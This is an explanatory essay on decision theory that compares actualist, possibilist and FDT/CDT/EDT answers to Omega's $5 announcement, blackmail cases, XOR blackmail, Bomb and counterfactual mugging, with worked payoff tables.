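Carneades, a leading critic of the Stoics in the second century BC, disliked this whole way of arguing. He argued instead that if every event had earlier causes, everything would happen by necessity and nothing would be in our power. Since some things are in our power, he concluded, not everything happens by fate. He also said that even Apollo could foretell only events whose natural causes made them necessary. If Carneades was right, Omega couldn't predict a payment that was up to you, but his argument gives you no reason to pay early.

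Scholars still disagree about how well the Stoics answered the Lazy Argument. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) accepts the common view that many of this later Aristotelian's attacks fail, but argues that his version of the Lazy Argument succeeds against Stoic determinism.

### When you expect to give in

A seizure isn't something you choose. You might instead pay later because you are weak-willed. Suppose you know that if you refuse Omega now, you will probably argue with it for an hour, miss a train, and then hand over the money anyway. You have three possible courses of action:

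- Refuse and keep refusing, which costs you nothing.
- Pay now, which costs you $5.
- Refuse, then give in after missing the train, which costs you $25.

Sometimes you can take the best course but don't expect to stick to it. The usual example in philosophy is Professor Procrastinate, from a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. Schwenkler and Bierson quote the case in full in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*. Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person to do it, and he has the time. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, and the review would be seriously delayed or never appear, which would be the worst outcome.

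Actualists think what you ought to do now depends on what you would actually do later, so Procrastinate should decline. Possibilists think it depends on what you could do, so he should accept, since he could then write the review. In the missed train case, possibilism implies that you should refuse Omega because you could keep refusing, while actualism implies that you should pay now if you would in fact give in later.

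White quotes an objection from David Enoch that favours the possibilists. If someone tells you to save a drowning child, answering "I'm not gonna" doesn't show that you have no duty to do it. On the other side, if Procrastinate ignores what he knows about himself, somebody else has to deal with the missing review. Hieronymi thinks he should decline, and that simply strengthening his resolve would be irresponsible.

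But declining keeps Procrastinate from accepting and then failing to write, as he predicted he would, whereas if you pay Omega now, you do what it predicted. So his case shows that you can plan around your own weakness, but not that you should give in to it early.

You often won't be certain what you would do later. White discusses a view of Jackson's on which you choose the act with the highest expected value, given how likely you are to follow through. In Omega's case, this gives the same threshold as before, a q of 0.2. The view can favour trying even when you expect to fail. In White's example, a criminal named Green stands outside a police station, knowing that if he goes in to confess, he will probably walk out again without saying a word. Confessing may be so important that he should go in anyway.

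### White's two Pierres

White accepts that you may use predictions about yourself, but thinks that expected value alone would excuse too much. If you expect that you would say something cruel to your mother on the phone on Mother's Day, it seems reasonable to email her instead. But expected value would also excuse Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal a friend's embarrassing secret eventually. He decides that he may as well tell it now, while it would impress a popular crowd.

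Telling the secret now may be better than telling it later for no benefit, but White thinks Pierre is still wrong to do it. Before Pierre predicted that he would betray his friend, impressing people wasn't a good enough reason to betray her, and the prediction doesn't make it one. By contrast, you send the email to spare your mother's feelings, which is also why you would have been kind on the phone.

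White turns this into a test he calls an anti-opportunism constraint. Let A be the best course, B the next best, and C a failed attempt at A. A reason for choosing B over C doesn't count if it also favours B over A. You may choose B only if the remaining reasons are strong enough to justify it, given the risk that attempting A will end in C.

A footnote describes a different Pierre, who predicts that if he doesn't tell the secret now, he will let it out later, when it would do much more damage to his friend's reputation. White thinks this Pierre could be justified in telling it now. His reason is to protect her reputation, which keeping the secret forever would also do, so it doesn't favour betrayal over loyalty.

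Paying Omega now to avoid missing your train passes the same test. You would also catch the train if you kept refusing, so wanting to catch it doesn't favour paying now over the best course, which is refusing for good. But suppose a friend is watching, and impressing her with your generosity now is worth $2 to you. On the expected-value view, paying now then costs you only $3, so the threshold for q falls from 5/25 to 3/25, or 0.12. White wouldn't let you count the $2, because it also favours paying now over refusing for good. If your q is 0.15, you should pay now on the expected-value view but refuse under White's constraint.

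You might also be able to lower q. Suppose q is 0.5, so refusing costs you $12.50 on average. If leaving your wallet with someone you trust lowers q to 0.1, refusing costs $2.50 on average, which is less than paying now.

White calls acts like this agency-supporting. His example is Patty, who is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full pack so that she won't have to spend $10 on another if she starts again. Keeping it makes her more likely to start again. White suggests that a person in Patty's position should care more about finding a plan that is likely to work than about limiting the cost of failure, though he isn't sure that this requires a second constraint. The small increase in her chance of quitting if she threw the pack away may be worth more than $10 anyway.

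### Hieronymi's amendment and the case for hedging

Hieronymi agrees with White about both Pierres but explains the contrast differently. White objects to treating your own weakness as an opportunity, but Hieronymi points out that the second Pierre also reasons from his weakness and does nothing wrong by it. In her view, the first Pierre goes wrong because he acts now on the kind of reason that he thinks would be a poor one for telling the secret later. She thinks a next-best plan should rest only on the reasons you would want to act on if you could rely on yourself.

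She suspects the second Pierre also seems more acceptable because he appears to have planned ahead, whereas the first seems to be making excuses while tempted. Someone who thinks of the pay-now argument only after Omega has asked for money should perhaps suspect that he is making excuses too.

Hieronymi's example of neuroscientists who can make you go for a walk includes a case much like paying now. You believe they will soon make you decide to walk, and you would rather not wait, so you go at once. You don't think walking is a bad idea, so you aren't giving in to anything. Paying Omega needs a stronger defence because you would prefer never to pay.

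Schwenkler and Bierson think White has drawn the line in the wrong place. They define hedging as choosing a safer course because you might not follow through on a better one, and they use a distinction of Anscombe's to explain when you may do it. "You can't move that, because the shelf would fall down" gives a reason, which you can weigh against others. "You can't castle now, because it's against the rules" limits which moves you may consider. Anscombe called such limits, which include rules, rights and promises, *logoi*.

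You may hedge when you are only weighing reasons. For example, a dieter may eat a small snack now if she would otherwise buy junk food later. Her prediction weakens the case for holding out, because holding out probably won't save her the calories, and it gives her a reason to snack now, because the later food is worse. These two effects correspond to a high q and a positive d. But someone keeping a religious fast can't justify a snack merely by predicting that she will break the fast later. Schwenkler and Bierson think Pierre is in the same position as the person fasting. He owes his friend loyalty, but he treats betraying her as just another bad outcome to minimize.

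On this account, Procrastinate is allowed to decline the invitation, but once he has accepted it, he is not allowed to drop the review for a more interesting project that he is more likely to finish. Schwenkler and Bierson call their position a moderate actualism, though they have doubts about the terms of the original debate.

Schwenkler and Bierson also offer counterexamples to White's test. In one, a billionaire will make a huge gift to charity if you complete a marathon, but to register you would have to miss your child's piano recital, and you doubt that you would finish the training. On White's view, the recital doesn't support declining, because it also favours declining over registering and completing the marathon. They find that incredible, even if you ought to register in the end.

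In another case, you are offered a job as a firefighter. You are slightly less fit than the next candidate and much more likely to lose your nerve. Public safety is the obvious reason to decline. But because you are less fit, public safety favours declining even over taking the job and being brave, so White's test excludes it. White could perhaps treat the danger from your cowardice and the danger from your lack of fitness as separate reasons, but he would then need a principle for dividing reasons. The marathon case is harder for him because there is only one recital.

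You normally have no duty to keep your $5, so Schwenkler and Bierson's account would let you pay Omega now to avoid a worse loss. But if you had promised your partner not to give any money to strangers today, you couldn't break that promise now just because you expected to break it later and miss your train. A serious enough harm might still justify breaking it. Similarly, Schwenkler and Bierson think you could break a promise to attend a friend's party if you learned that it would be in a casino, where you might start gambling again and ruin your family.

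For someone who expects to give in to Omega after missing a train, the positions compare as follows:

| Position | May you pay now? |
|---|---|
| Possibilism | No, if you are able to keep refusing |
| Actualism | Yes, if you would in fact give in at greater cost |
| Expected value | Yes, if q is above the threshold |
| White | Yes, if reasons that don't also favour paying over refusing for good are sufficient |
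| Hieronymi | Yes, if you would endorse your reason for paying even if you could rely on yourself |
| Schwenkler and Bierson | Yes, if the costs favour it and no promise or rule excludes them |

In every row that allows you to pay, you need some evidence that refusing now would leave you worse off. The announcement alone doesn't provide it unless Omega is close to infallible about people who refuse at first. All six positions also start after Omega has spoken. Eliezer Yudkowsky's reply to the pay-now argument concerned an earlier moment, since being frightened enough to pay makes you more likely to hear the announcement at all.

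## Refusing as a policy, and the case of blackmail

The man who proposed the pay-now argument had said he would pay at once. Yudkowsky answered that this willingness made him much more likely to hear the announcement, "for no better reason than that you were frightened enough". An Omega that is never wrong can say "you will pay" only to someone who will, so anyone who would pay on hearing those words makes it possible for Omega to say them to him truthfully.

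Elsewhere in the discussion, Yudkowsky said that if people did hand over $5 when told that they would, he might well go around making such predictions.

### A thousand people with each policy

Suppose 1,000 people have a policy of paying whenever a reliable predictor, Omega, announces that they will, and another 1,000 have a policy of refusing. Omega is willing to approach all 2,000 but makes the announcement only when it will be true.

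| Policy | People who hear the announcement | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1,000 | $5,000 | $5 |
| Refuse | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The refusers never have to resist anything, because Omega has nothing true to tell them.

A defender of paying now could object that refusers have seizures too. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 refusers have the medical condition from the earlier example, so that resisting would cause a seizure and cost them $25 each. Omega can truthfully make its announcement to those 10. Together they lose $250, which averages $0.25 for each person with the policy, while the payers still lose $5 each. Refusing becomes the worse policy only if more than 200 of the 1,000 refusers are liable to seizures. The threshold for paying now is also 0.2, but here it is a proportion of everyone who adopts the policy, not only of those who have heard the announcement and refused.

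Unlike the other 990, the 10 unlucky refusers have heard Omega speak, and each will lose $25 by resisting. If one of them could prevent the seizure by paying willingly, he would do better to pay, even though refusing is the better policy. The pay-now argument is about someone in his position, while Yudkowsky's reply is about someone whom Omega has not yet approached. The argument's author told Yudkowsky that they were conditioning on different things, and later said that he had no quarrel with the conclusion.

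### What the reply assumes

Yudkowsky's reply works only if your policy affects whether you hear the announcement. Suppose a man on a street corner tells every passer-by "you will give me $5", or Omega judges you by how generous your neighbours are. In either case, all 2,000 people hear the same words, whatever their policy. Refusing still saves you $5, but only because paying gets you nothing, which you already knew.

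It is less clear whether the reply helps someone who has already heard the announcement. Another participant explained the reply as a small version of Newcomb's problem, in which you choose a decision theory and Omega then asks for $5 only if that theory would lead you to pay. But someone who has already heard Omega speak can't go back and choose a different theory. A follower of CDT would have committed in advance to refusing, since that would have caused Omega to leave her alone, but once Omega has spoken she can no longer affect whether it speaks. A follower of FDT asks what her decision procedure should output on hearing the announcement, and the answer is the same before and after she hears it.

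With $5 at stake and no threat, this makes no difference, because both of them refuse. They disagree when refusing has a cost.

### A blackmailer who checks first

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost you and her $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless you pay $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. Since she doesn't want to ruin herself, she starts the program only if she predicts you will pay. The program then sends you a letter.

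Followers of CDT and EDT who get the letter compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, and they pay. The blackmailer knows this, so she sends them letters. Followers of FDT refuse, because if their decision procedure outputs "pay", they get a letter and lose $1,000, but if it outputs "refuse", a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never writes to them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes, wrongly predicting payment with a probability of 0.0009. If 10,000 people have each policy, the expected losses are:

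| Policy | Letters received | Loss per letter | Total loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10,000 | $1,000 | $10,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | 9 | $1,000,000 | $9,000,000 | $900 |

A follower of FDT still refuses. If the probability of a mistake were 0.0011, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and she would pay. (The paper gives this second error rate as 0.011%, but the arithmetic requires 0.11%.)

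The two policies cost the same when 0.1% of refusers get a letter. That figure includes letters from blackmailers who make no predictions. If one blackmailer in 500 starts the program regardless of what the victim will do, refusing costs at least $2,000 on average, and paying is the better policy.

The nine refusers in the table have each received a letter, and each knows the blackmailer misjudged her. Yudkowsky and Soares think they should still refuse. One of their arguments is that followers of CDT and EDT would pay to bind themselves in advance to refuse. If it is rational to bind yourself to an act, they argue, it is rational to act as though you had. They acknowledge that these are "odd conclusions".

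A causal decision theorist might be able to refuse without changing theories. Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate your thoughts. On a functionalist view of the mind, which identifies mental states by what they do, the simulation would be conscious and could not tell that it was a simulation. He concludes that CDT then recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

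The same reasoning gives a less definite answer for blackmail, because CDT supports whichever choice you already expect to make. Suppose the blackmailer runs one perfect simulation of you reading the letter, and the simulated person cares about what happens to the real one. If you are sure that you will refuse, you should conclude that you are the simulation, because the real person will never get a letter. Refusing then protects the real person and costs nothing. But if you are sure that you will pay, you could be either one. If you treat the two as equally likely, you should pay, because refusing would lose an extra $999,000 if you are real and save only $1,000 if you are the simulation.

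### XOR blackmail

In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, EDT and CDT disagree. You have heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 worth of damage to your house, and you don't know whether it is true. A greedy predictor with a strong reputation for honesty finds out. It also predicts how you would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

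- Your house has termites.
- You will pay the $1,000 on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule, and we can assume the predictor is infallible. The case is called XOR blackmail after the logical operation "exclusive or", which requires exactly one of two statements to be true. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a version in which a researcher demands $100 million from an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market, and a possible scandal replaces the termites.

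There are four possible situations:

| Termites? | Your policy | Do you get the letter? | Your loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Pay | Yes | $1,000 |
| No | Refuse | No | $0 |
| Yes | Pay | No | $1,000,000 |
| Yes | Refuse | Yes | $1,000,000 |

Suppose you have received the letter and you follow EDT. If you pay, your house has no termites and you lose only $1,000, but if you refuse, it has termites and you lose $1,000,000. Paying is much better news, so you pay.

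A follower of CDT starts from her credence that she has termites, which we can call t. Paying does nothing to termites, so she uses the same t for both acts:

- Pay: an expected loss of t × $1,000,000 + $1,000
- Refuse: an expected loss of t × $1,000,000

Refusing is $1,000 better whatever t is. A follower of FDT refuses too, but she works out what each policy would cost her. If 1% of houses have termites, the expected losses are:

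- Pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Refuse: 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000

The difference of $990 comes entirely from letters to people whose houses are fine. Out of 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, 10 in each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 990 payers who don't have termites and to the 10 refusers who do. The policy of paying therefore changes who gets a letter but doesn't save any houses. Paying looks much better than refusing if you count only people who get a letter, because those payers lose $1,000 each and those refusers lose $1,000,000 each.

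XOR blackmail is a better test of EDT than a bare announcement, because a bare announcement doesn't link your payment to any other fact you care about. The termite letter does, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that any competent predictor who knows that someone follows EDT can use this method to take her money. More elaborate versions of EDT don't help her. She pays even if she knows herself perfectly and knows beforehand that she will pay. If she were certain that she would refuse, she wouldn't pay, because EDT can't assign a value to an act with probability 0.

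She would also have chosen to refuse if she had decided before any letter could arrive. Her policy is not evidence about termites, so she would prefer the expected loss of $10,000 from refusing to the $10,990 from paying. She would pay up to $990 to bind herself to refusing.

Followers of CDT and FDT both refuse to pay, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose a follower of each theory gets the letter, refuses, and has termites. The follower of CDT says that if she had paid, she would still have got the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. That would mean an infallible predictor had made a mistake. The follower of FDT says that if she had paid, the predictor would have foreseen it and not written to her.

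Isaacs and Levinstein agree that XOR blackmail supports Lewis's charge that EDT manages the news, but they think a case of their own, without an exotic predictor, supports it more strongly. John's captors have tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light in his cell signals the result with 90% reliability, red for tails and green for heads. When he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is also red. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he always responds to a red light in the same way.

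If John is someone who doesn't pay, a red light means that his chance of torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, his chance is still 90% if both lights are red, but 50% if this red light followed a green one that he has forgotten. Since he can't tell which happened, his credence that he will be tortured should fall between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though John's $1 only makes the light less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this result depends on a disputed view of how to update your beliefs when you don't know which round you are in.

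### Paying one dollar to avoid ruin

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and that you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. He thinks you should obviously pay. A follower of FDT refuses because, if she were someone who refused, she probably wouldn't have been blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant when she is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose to avoid it.

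He adds two conditions. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so someone who refuses can still end up in this situation. You are also rationally certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so you can't refuse in order to discourage future blackmailers.

By Yudkowsky and Soares's arithmetic, if ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only when the blackmailer is reliable enough that fewer than one refuser in a million gets the demand. You would have to be very confident that the rate is that low before choosing ruin over a loss of $1. Schwarz's objection would remain even if you were.

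Schwarz concedes that the objection is weak in one respect, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises that both accept, so he also examines the claim that followers of FDT do better. Among people who have received a blackmail demand, followers of CDT do far better, since they lose only the payment while followers of FDT lose everything. Followers of FDT do better only if you also count how rarely they receive a demand. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to count this when the difference results from the agent's own dispositions, and he compares it to asking which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent. But the answer depends on the environment, since the engineer should choose another rule in a world where somebody set out to punish followers of FDT.

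Yudkowsky and Soares would call that world unfair. They claim that FDT is superior only in problems where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. They acknowledge that they have no precise definition of fairness.

In reply, Schwarz offers a case in which people who follow FDT do badly even though nobody punishes them for following it. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. You have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might well not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So a follower of FDT has children and is miserable, while a follower of CDT avoids the misery by not having them.

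Schwarz also objects to what FDT evaluates. To judge the act of refusing a blackmailer, a follower of FDT mostly considers cases in which no one blackmails her, so she has nothing to refuse. Schwarz suggests that the theory should stop claiming to describe what would happen if she refused. It could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who would refuse. That would fit Yudkowsky's reply about the $5, which depends only on what kind of person you are.

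Schwarz also describes how a follower of CDT could resist blackmail. If she is so proud that she would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than submit, refusing has better effects by her own standards. A blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. In mechanical blackmail, her pride would have to be worth more than $999,000 to her, the difference between the two losses. If Schwarz were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would choose a follower of CDT who cares about what happens to others.

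### Choosing an outcome you know is worse

Schwarz's objection is about a single case, but the philosopher Will MacAskill turns a similar thought into a general principle in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Guaranteed Payoffs is the principle that if you know what state the world is in and exactly how good the result of each option will be, you should choose the option with the best result. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy it.

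His counterexample is called Bomb. You have to take one of two transparent boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs you $100. You can see a live bomb in Left, and you will burn to death if you take that box. According to *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, Omega puts a bomb in Left if it predicts that you would take Right on seeing it, and otherwise leaves Left empty. Omega is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict your actions again.

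MacAskill argues that a follower of FDT takes Left, knowing that she will burn to death, while followers of CDT and EDT take Right. FDT recommends Left because someone with a policy of taking Left meets a bomb only once in a trillion trillion times and otherwise saves $100. Taking Right would be the better policy only if we priced her death at more than $100 trillion trillion.

Refusing to pay a blackmailer after the letter has arrived violates Guaranteed Payoffs in the same way, because you choose to lose $1,000,000 when you know you could pay and lose only $1,000. You can refuse without violating it when Omega merely announces that you will pay, because refusing then costs you nothing.

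One defender of FDT replied that the principle assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether to evaluate an act before or after you learn your situation. Taking Left has the higher expected utility if you evaluate it before the prediction.

Joe Carlsmith's reply is more cautious. He is convinced that CDT is wrong, mainly because of a case involving two identical computer programs. In this case, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself, and a perfect copy of you is in a distant room with the same inputs. Each of you can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for yourself. A follower of CDT takes the $1,000, since her choice can't affect the copy. Carlsmith thinks this is crazy, because the copy is certain to do whatever you do. For example, you could get a message written on the whiteboard in its room by writing it on your own.

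Carlsmith distinguishes this case from those in which you should merely have committed yourself beforehand. Both copies still have their choice to make, and sending the money is better for you by any calculation that accounts for the match between you. By contrast, someone who has opened a blackmail letter has already lost the chance to prevent it. To conclude that she should refuse, she has to evaluate her policy from a standpoint that ignores what she now knows. Carlsmith suspects that attractive alternatives to CDT need some such step. Following them would then sometimes mean taking a payoff you know for certain is lower, but he doesn't think this objection is decisive. He also suspects that part of the dispute is about words.

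Carlsmith is more worried about how much you should forget. You might ignore the letter but remember that its author is a good predictor. If you ignored that too, you would have to consider blackmailers who never predict anything, and if more than one in 1,000 blackmailers were like that, paying would be the better policy. He finds it extremely unclear which standpoint is correct and what policy it would recommend.

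### Treating the predictor as another player

A proposal called pragmatic FDT tries to avoid the question of what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output. An agent who follows it decides in four steps:

1. Work out the best act according to CDT and its expected utility.
2. Look for processes in the world that probably match her own way of deciding.
3. For each match, find the best way for her to respond to inputs if the other process responds as she does, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real.
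4. Adopt the best response if it beats CDT's act. Otherwise, do what CDT recommends.

Two processes can match even if their outputs look different. MacAskill described a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before an answer exactly when ours would not. He thought no fact could settle whether the two run the same algorithm. In pragmatic FDT, they match because you can translate one calculator's outputs into the other's. The agent looks for matches by ordinary means, such as inspecting code, testing both processes on many inputs, or checking a predictor's record in randomised trials.

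This gives a practical test of whether your policy affects an announcement. Suppose Omega bases its prediction in Newcomb's problem on nationality, expecting Scots to take one box and English people to take both. Your choice can't change your nationality, so you should take both boxes. If Omega instead simulates you, the simulation matches your decision, so you should take one.

The same proposal distinguishes a straight predictor, which knows what will happen, from a counterfactual predictor, which knows what you would have done in a situation that may never arise. To leave refusers alone, Omega has to be a counterfactual predictor, because it has to know how they would have responded to words it never says to them. According to the proposal, such a predictor is really another player in a game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything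 if the other rejects the offer. Responders reject very unequal splits, so proposers learn to offer fairer ones.

On this view, Bomb resembles a ransomware attack. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, it suffers a large loss, but the extortionist has wasted effort and attracted the police. So the extortionist attacks only companies it expects to pay. A company with a policy of refusing is almost never attacked, though once in a trillion trillion times it is, and it loses its data. That rare loss comes with a policy that otherwise protects the company. Critics of FDT judge the one bad case, while its defenders judge the policy, and on this view the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is correct.

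Unlike Bomb, the blackmail case includes a loss to the extortionist when the company refuses, which gives the extortionist a reason to leave refusers alone. An Omega that wants nothing has no such reason, so we have to take its rule on trust.

Pragmatic FDT's advice on extortion is also less clear than it first appears. Its author writes that the agent falls back on CDT when others try to extort money from her by reasoning about predictions. That works in XOR blackmail, where CDT recommends refusing. But he expects a follower of CDT to pay in the ransomware case, so an agent who fell back on CDT there would pay the extortionist.

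### An offer that a follower of CDT accepts

CDT recommends refusing both a bare announcement and XOR blackmail. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) shows that a predictor can still take money from CDT's followers without threatening them, by making an offer that the buyer is free to decline.

A seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she predicted what you would do and put $3 in each box she expected you not to buy. You both believe her predictions are 75% accurate. You know all the rules, and you have no way of choosing at random that she can't predict.

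Whichever box you buy, it has a 25% chance of containing $3. On average, you get back $0.75 for your $1 and the seller keeps $0.25, so a follower of EDT buys neither box.

A follower of CDT treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂, which add up to 1, be her credences that the seller predicted she would buy nothing, box 1 or box 2, respectively. Box 1 contains money unless the seller predicted that she would buy it, so the probability that it contains money is p₀ + p₂. For box 2, it is p₀ + p₁. The two probabilities sum to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of 0.5 or more of containing money. By CDT's calculation, the expected value of buying that box is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1, or $0.50, so she buys a box. As soon as she has paid, she takes her own choice into account and realises that the box is probably empty.

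If the seller were right only 55% of the time rather than 75%, she could still make a profit by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. A buyer who follows CDT would value at least one box at $0.05 or more above its price, but would on average get back 0.45 × $2.10, or about $0.95.

The most obvious defence is to choose by tossing a coin. If the seller can't predict the toss, she will be right only half the time and lose money. But Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that CDT never strictly prefers the coin, since it permits randomising only when the two boxes seem equally good. A seller who could see the buyer toss a coin could also empty both boxes in response, which would give a follower of CDT a reason not to toss one. They add that a computer program that always does the same thing with the same inputs can't be unpredictable to someone who has its source code. People aren't very good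 at being unpredictable either. Over about 2.2 million rounds against people, one online rock-paper-scissors program reportedly won 61% more rounds than it lost.

Neal, who defends CDT, discusses a related problem called Newcomb insurance, in which you make decisions in sequence. He argues that nobody could set it up by realistic means. He accepts that CDT can be unstable in a version with simulated thoughts, but thinks there are reasonable ways to resolve the instability and reach a sensible decision.

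Oesterheld and Conitzer then add a second offer, which turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT knows on Monday that she will buy a box on Tuesday and should expect to lose $0.25. She can't bind herself to refuse, so she pays the $0.20. Like the man who feared a seizure, she wants to pay now to avoid a worse loss later, but her later loss would come from following her own theory.

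## Counterfactual mugging

Paying can be the better policy if Omega rewards it. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) described the puzzle that later prompted the question about the $5. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Omega is honest and predicts perfectly. You hadn't heard of this game before the coin landed.

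| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on tails | Gain $10,000 | Lose $100 | Gain $4,950 |
| Refuse on tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. Nesov rules out the usual ways of recovering the loss by assuming that you will never see Omega again and that your choice will affect nothing else. He also assumes that the coin lands tails in nearly all the parallel worlds that some interpretations of quantum mechanics describe, so almost no copies of you receive the $10,000.

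Paying can be the better policy even if Omega sometimes predicts wrongly. Suppose Omega predicts both payers and refusers correctly with probability s. Payers then average 0.5 × s × $10,000 − $50, and refusers, whom Omega sometimes rewards by mistake, average 0.5 × (1 − s) × $10,000. Payers average more than refusers when s is above 0.505.

Followers of CDT and EDT refuse to pay once they know that the coin landed tails, because paying would neither cause anything good nor be evidence of anything good.

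With the bare announcement, Omega predicts that you will pay, but nothing depends on the prediction, so a policy of paying only loses you $5. In Nesov's case, Omega predicts what you do on tails, and that prediction determines what you get on heads. Anyone who cares how well the whole policy does therefore has a reason to pay. Being asked to pay is also no evidence about whether you will, because Omega asks everyone whose coin lands tails.

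### The commitment you never made

Nesov says that if you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract with a third party to lose $1,000 if you refused Omega, which would have made paying $100 the cheaper option. A follower of CDT would have signed too, as long as signing could still affect the prediction. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if a predictor in Newcomb's problem bases its prediction on your DNA at birth, CDT gives you no reason to commit to taking one box at any later time.

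One commenter answered the objection that you didn't sign anything by imagining that the coin had landed heads. Omega tells you that it would have given you $10,000, but it predicted that you would have refused to pay on tails. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays. The commenter argued that to be that sort of person, you have to pay when the coin does land tails.

The obvious objection is that wishing you had made a commitment doesn't mean you have made one. Suppose you meant to insure your house last year but forgot, and there was no fire. Buying insurance would have been sensible, but you don't now send the insurer a year's premium. Another forum contributor noticed that Newcomb's problem is different. If you take one box there, as though you had committed yourself, the predictor has treated you as committed and you get the million. When Omega's coin has landed tails,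 you would prefer not to have committed yourself, and refusing to pay shows that you hadn't.

A defender of paying can answer that the insurer would not have covered a fire in return for a premium you were going to send later, whereas Omega would have given you the $10,000 based on what you would do on tails. The late premium could therefore never have gained you anything, while a disposition to pay Omega had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss. This shows that the disposition was valuable, but not that someone who has seen tails, and cares only about the money he can still get or lose, has a reason to act on it.

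In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) offers cohesive decision theory, on which you should pay. On this theory, you should do whatever you would have bound yourself to do, judging by your initial credences, even if you never had the chance to bind yourself. Meacham developed it in response to the Binding Principle, which he draws from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. According to this principle, a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves.

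In their example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she accepts infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10. Taking each piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

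Meacham thinks you can't defend a theory by saying that its followers would be all right if they could bind themselves, because that only means they would be all right in a different situation. Some rules, including his own, let Eve stop without binding herself.

He also considers the natural objection that you should act on what you believe now, not on what you believed at first. He replies that if "should" means maximizing expected utility by your current credences, the objection assumes standard decision theory. He would choose between the theories by asking which gives the intuitively correct verdicts. This test helps him with Eve, because everyone wants to save her, but it helps much less with Omega, because people's intuitions about paying the $100 are themselves in dispute.

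### Changing your mind when you learn something

A related argument for paying appeals to consistency over time. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz states the principle of Dynamic Consistency, on which a plan is rational to choose if and only if it is rational to carry out. Before the toss, the rational plan is to pay on tails, so if the coin lands tails and you refuse, you abandon a plan that was rational to choose.

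People often abandon good plans when they learn something new, and you have learned how the coin landed. In *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, Schwarz discusses only choices with no relevant information arriving between them, so a principle that holds for those choices need not hold after a coin toss.

A forum participant who favours paying replied that learning the coin landed tails shouldn't change your plan to pay Omega, because the plan already covered that case. If you plan to go to the grocery store and then learn that it is closed, you may reasonably go home. But it would be odd to go home for that reason if your plan was to go to the store even if it was closed.

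The answer is good, but the two cases differ in why you made the plan. You would plan to visit a closed store only if you saw some use in going there. You planned to pay on tails because of what you would get on heads, and you now know you won't get it. Your probability for heads has fallen from 0.5 to 0, and whether you should pay depends on whether you should keep using the old probability.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) keeps using the prior probabilities after an observation, hence the name. Its followers can still respond to what they see, since a policy may prescribe one act on heads and another on tails. But they still count the outcomes that their observations have ruled out.

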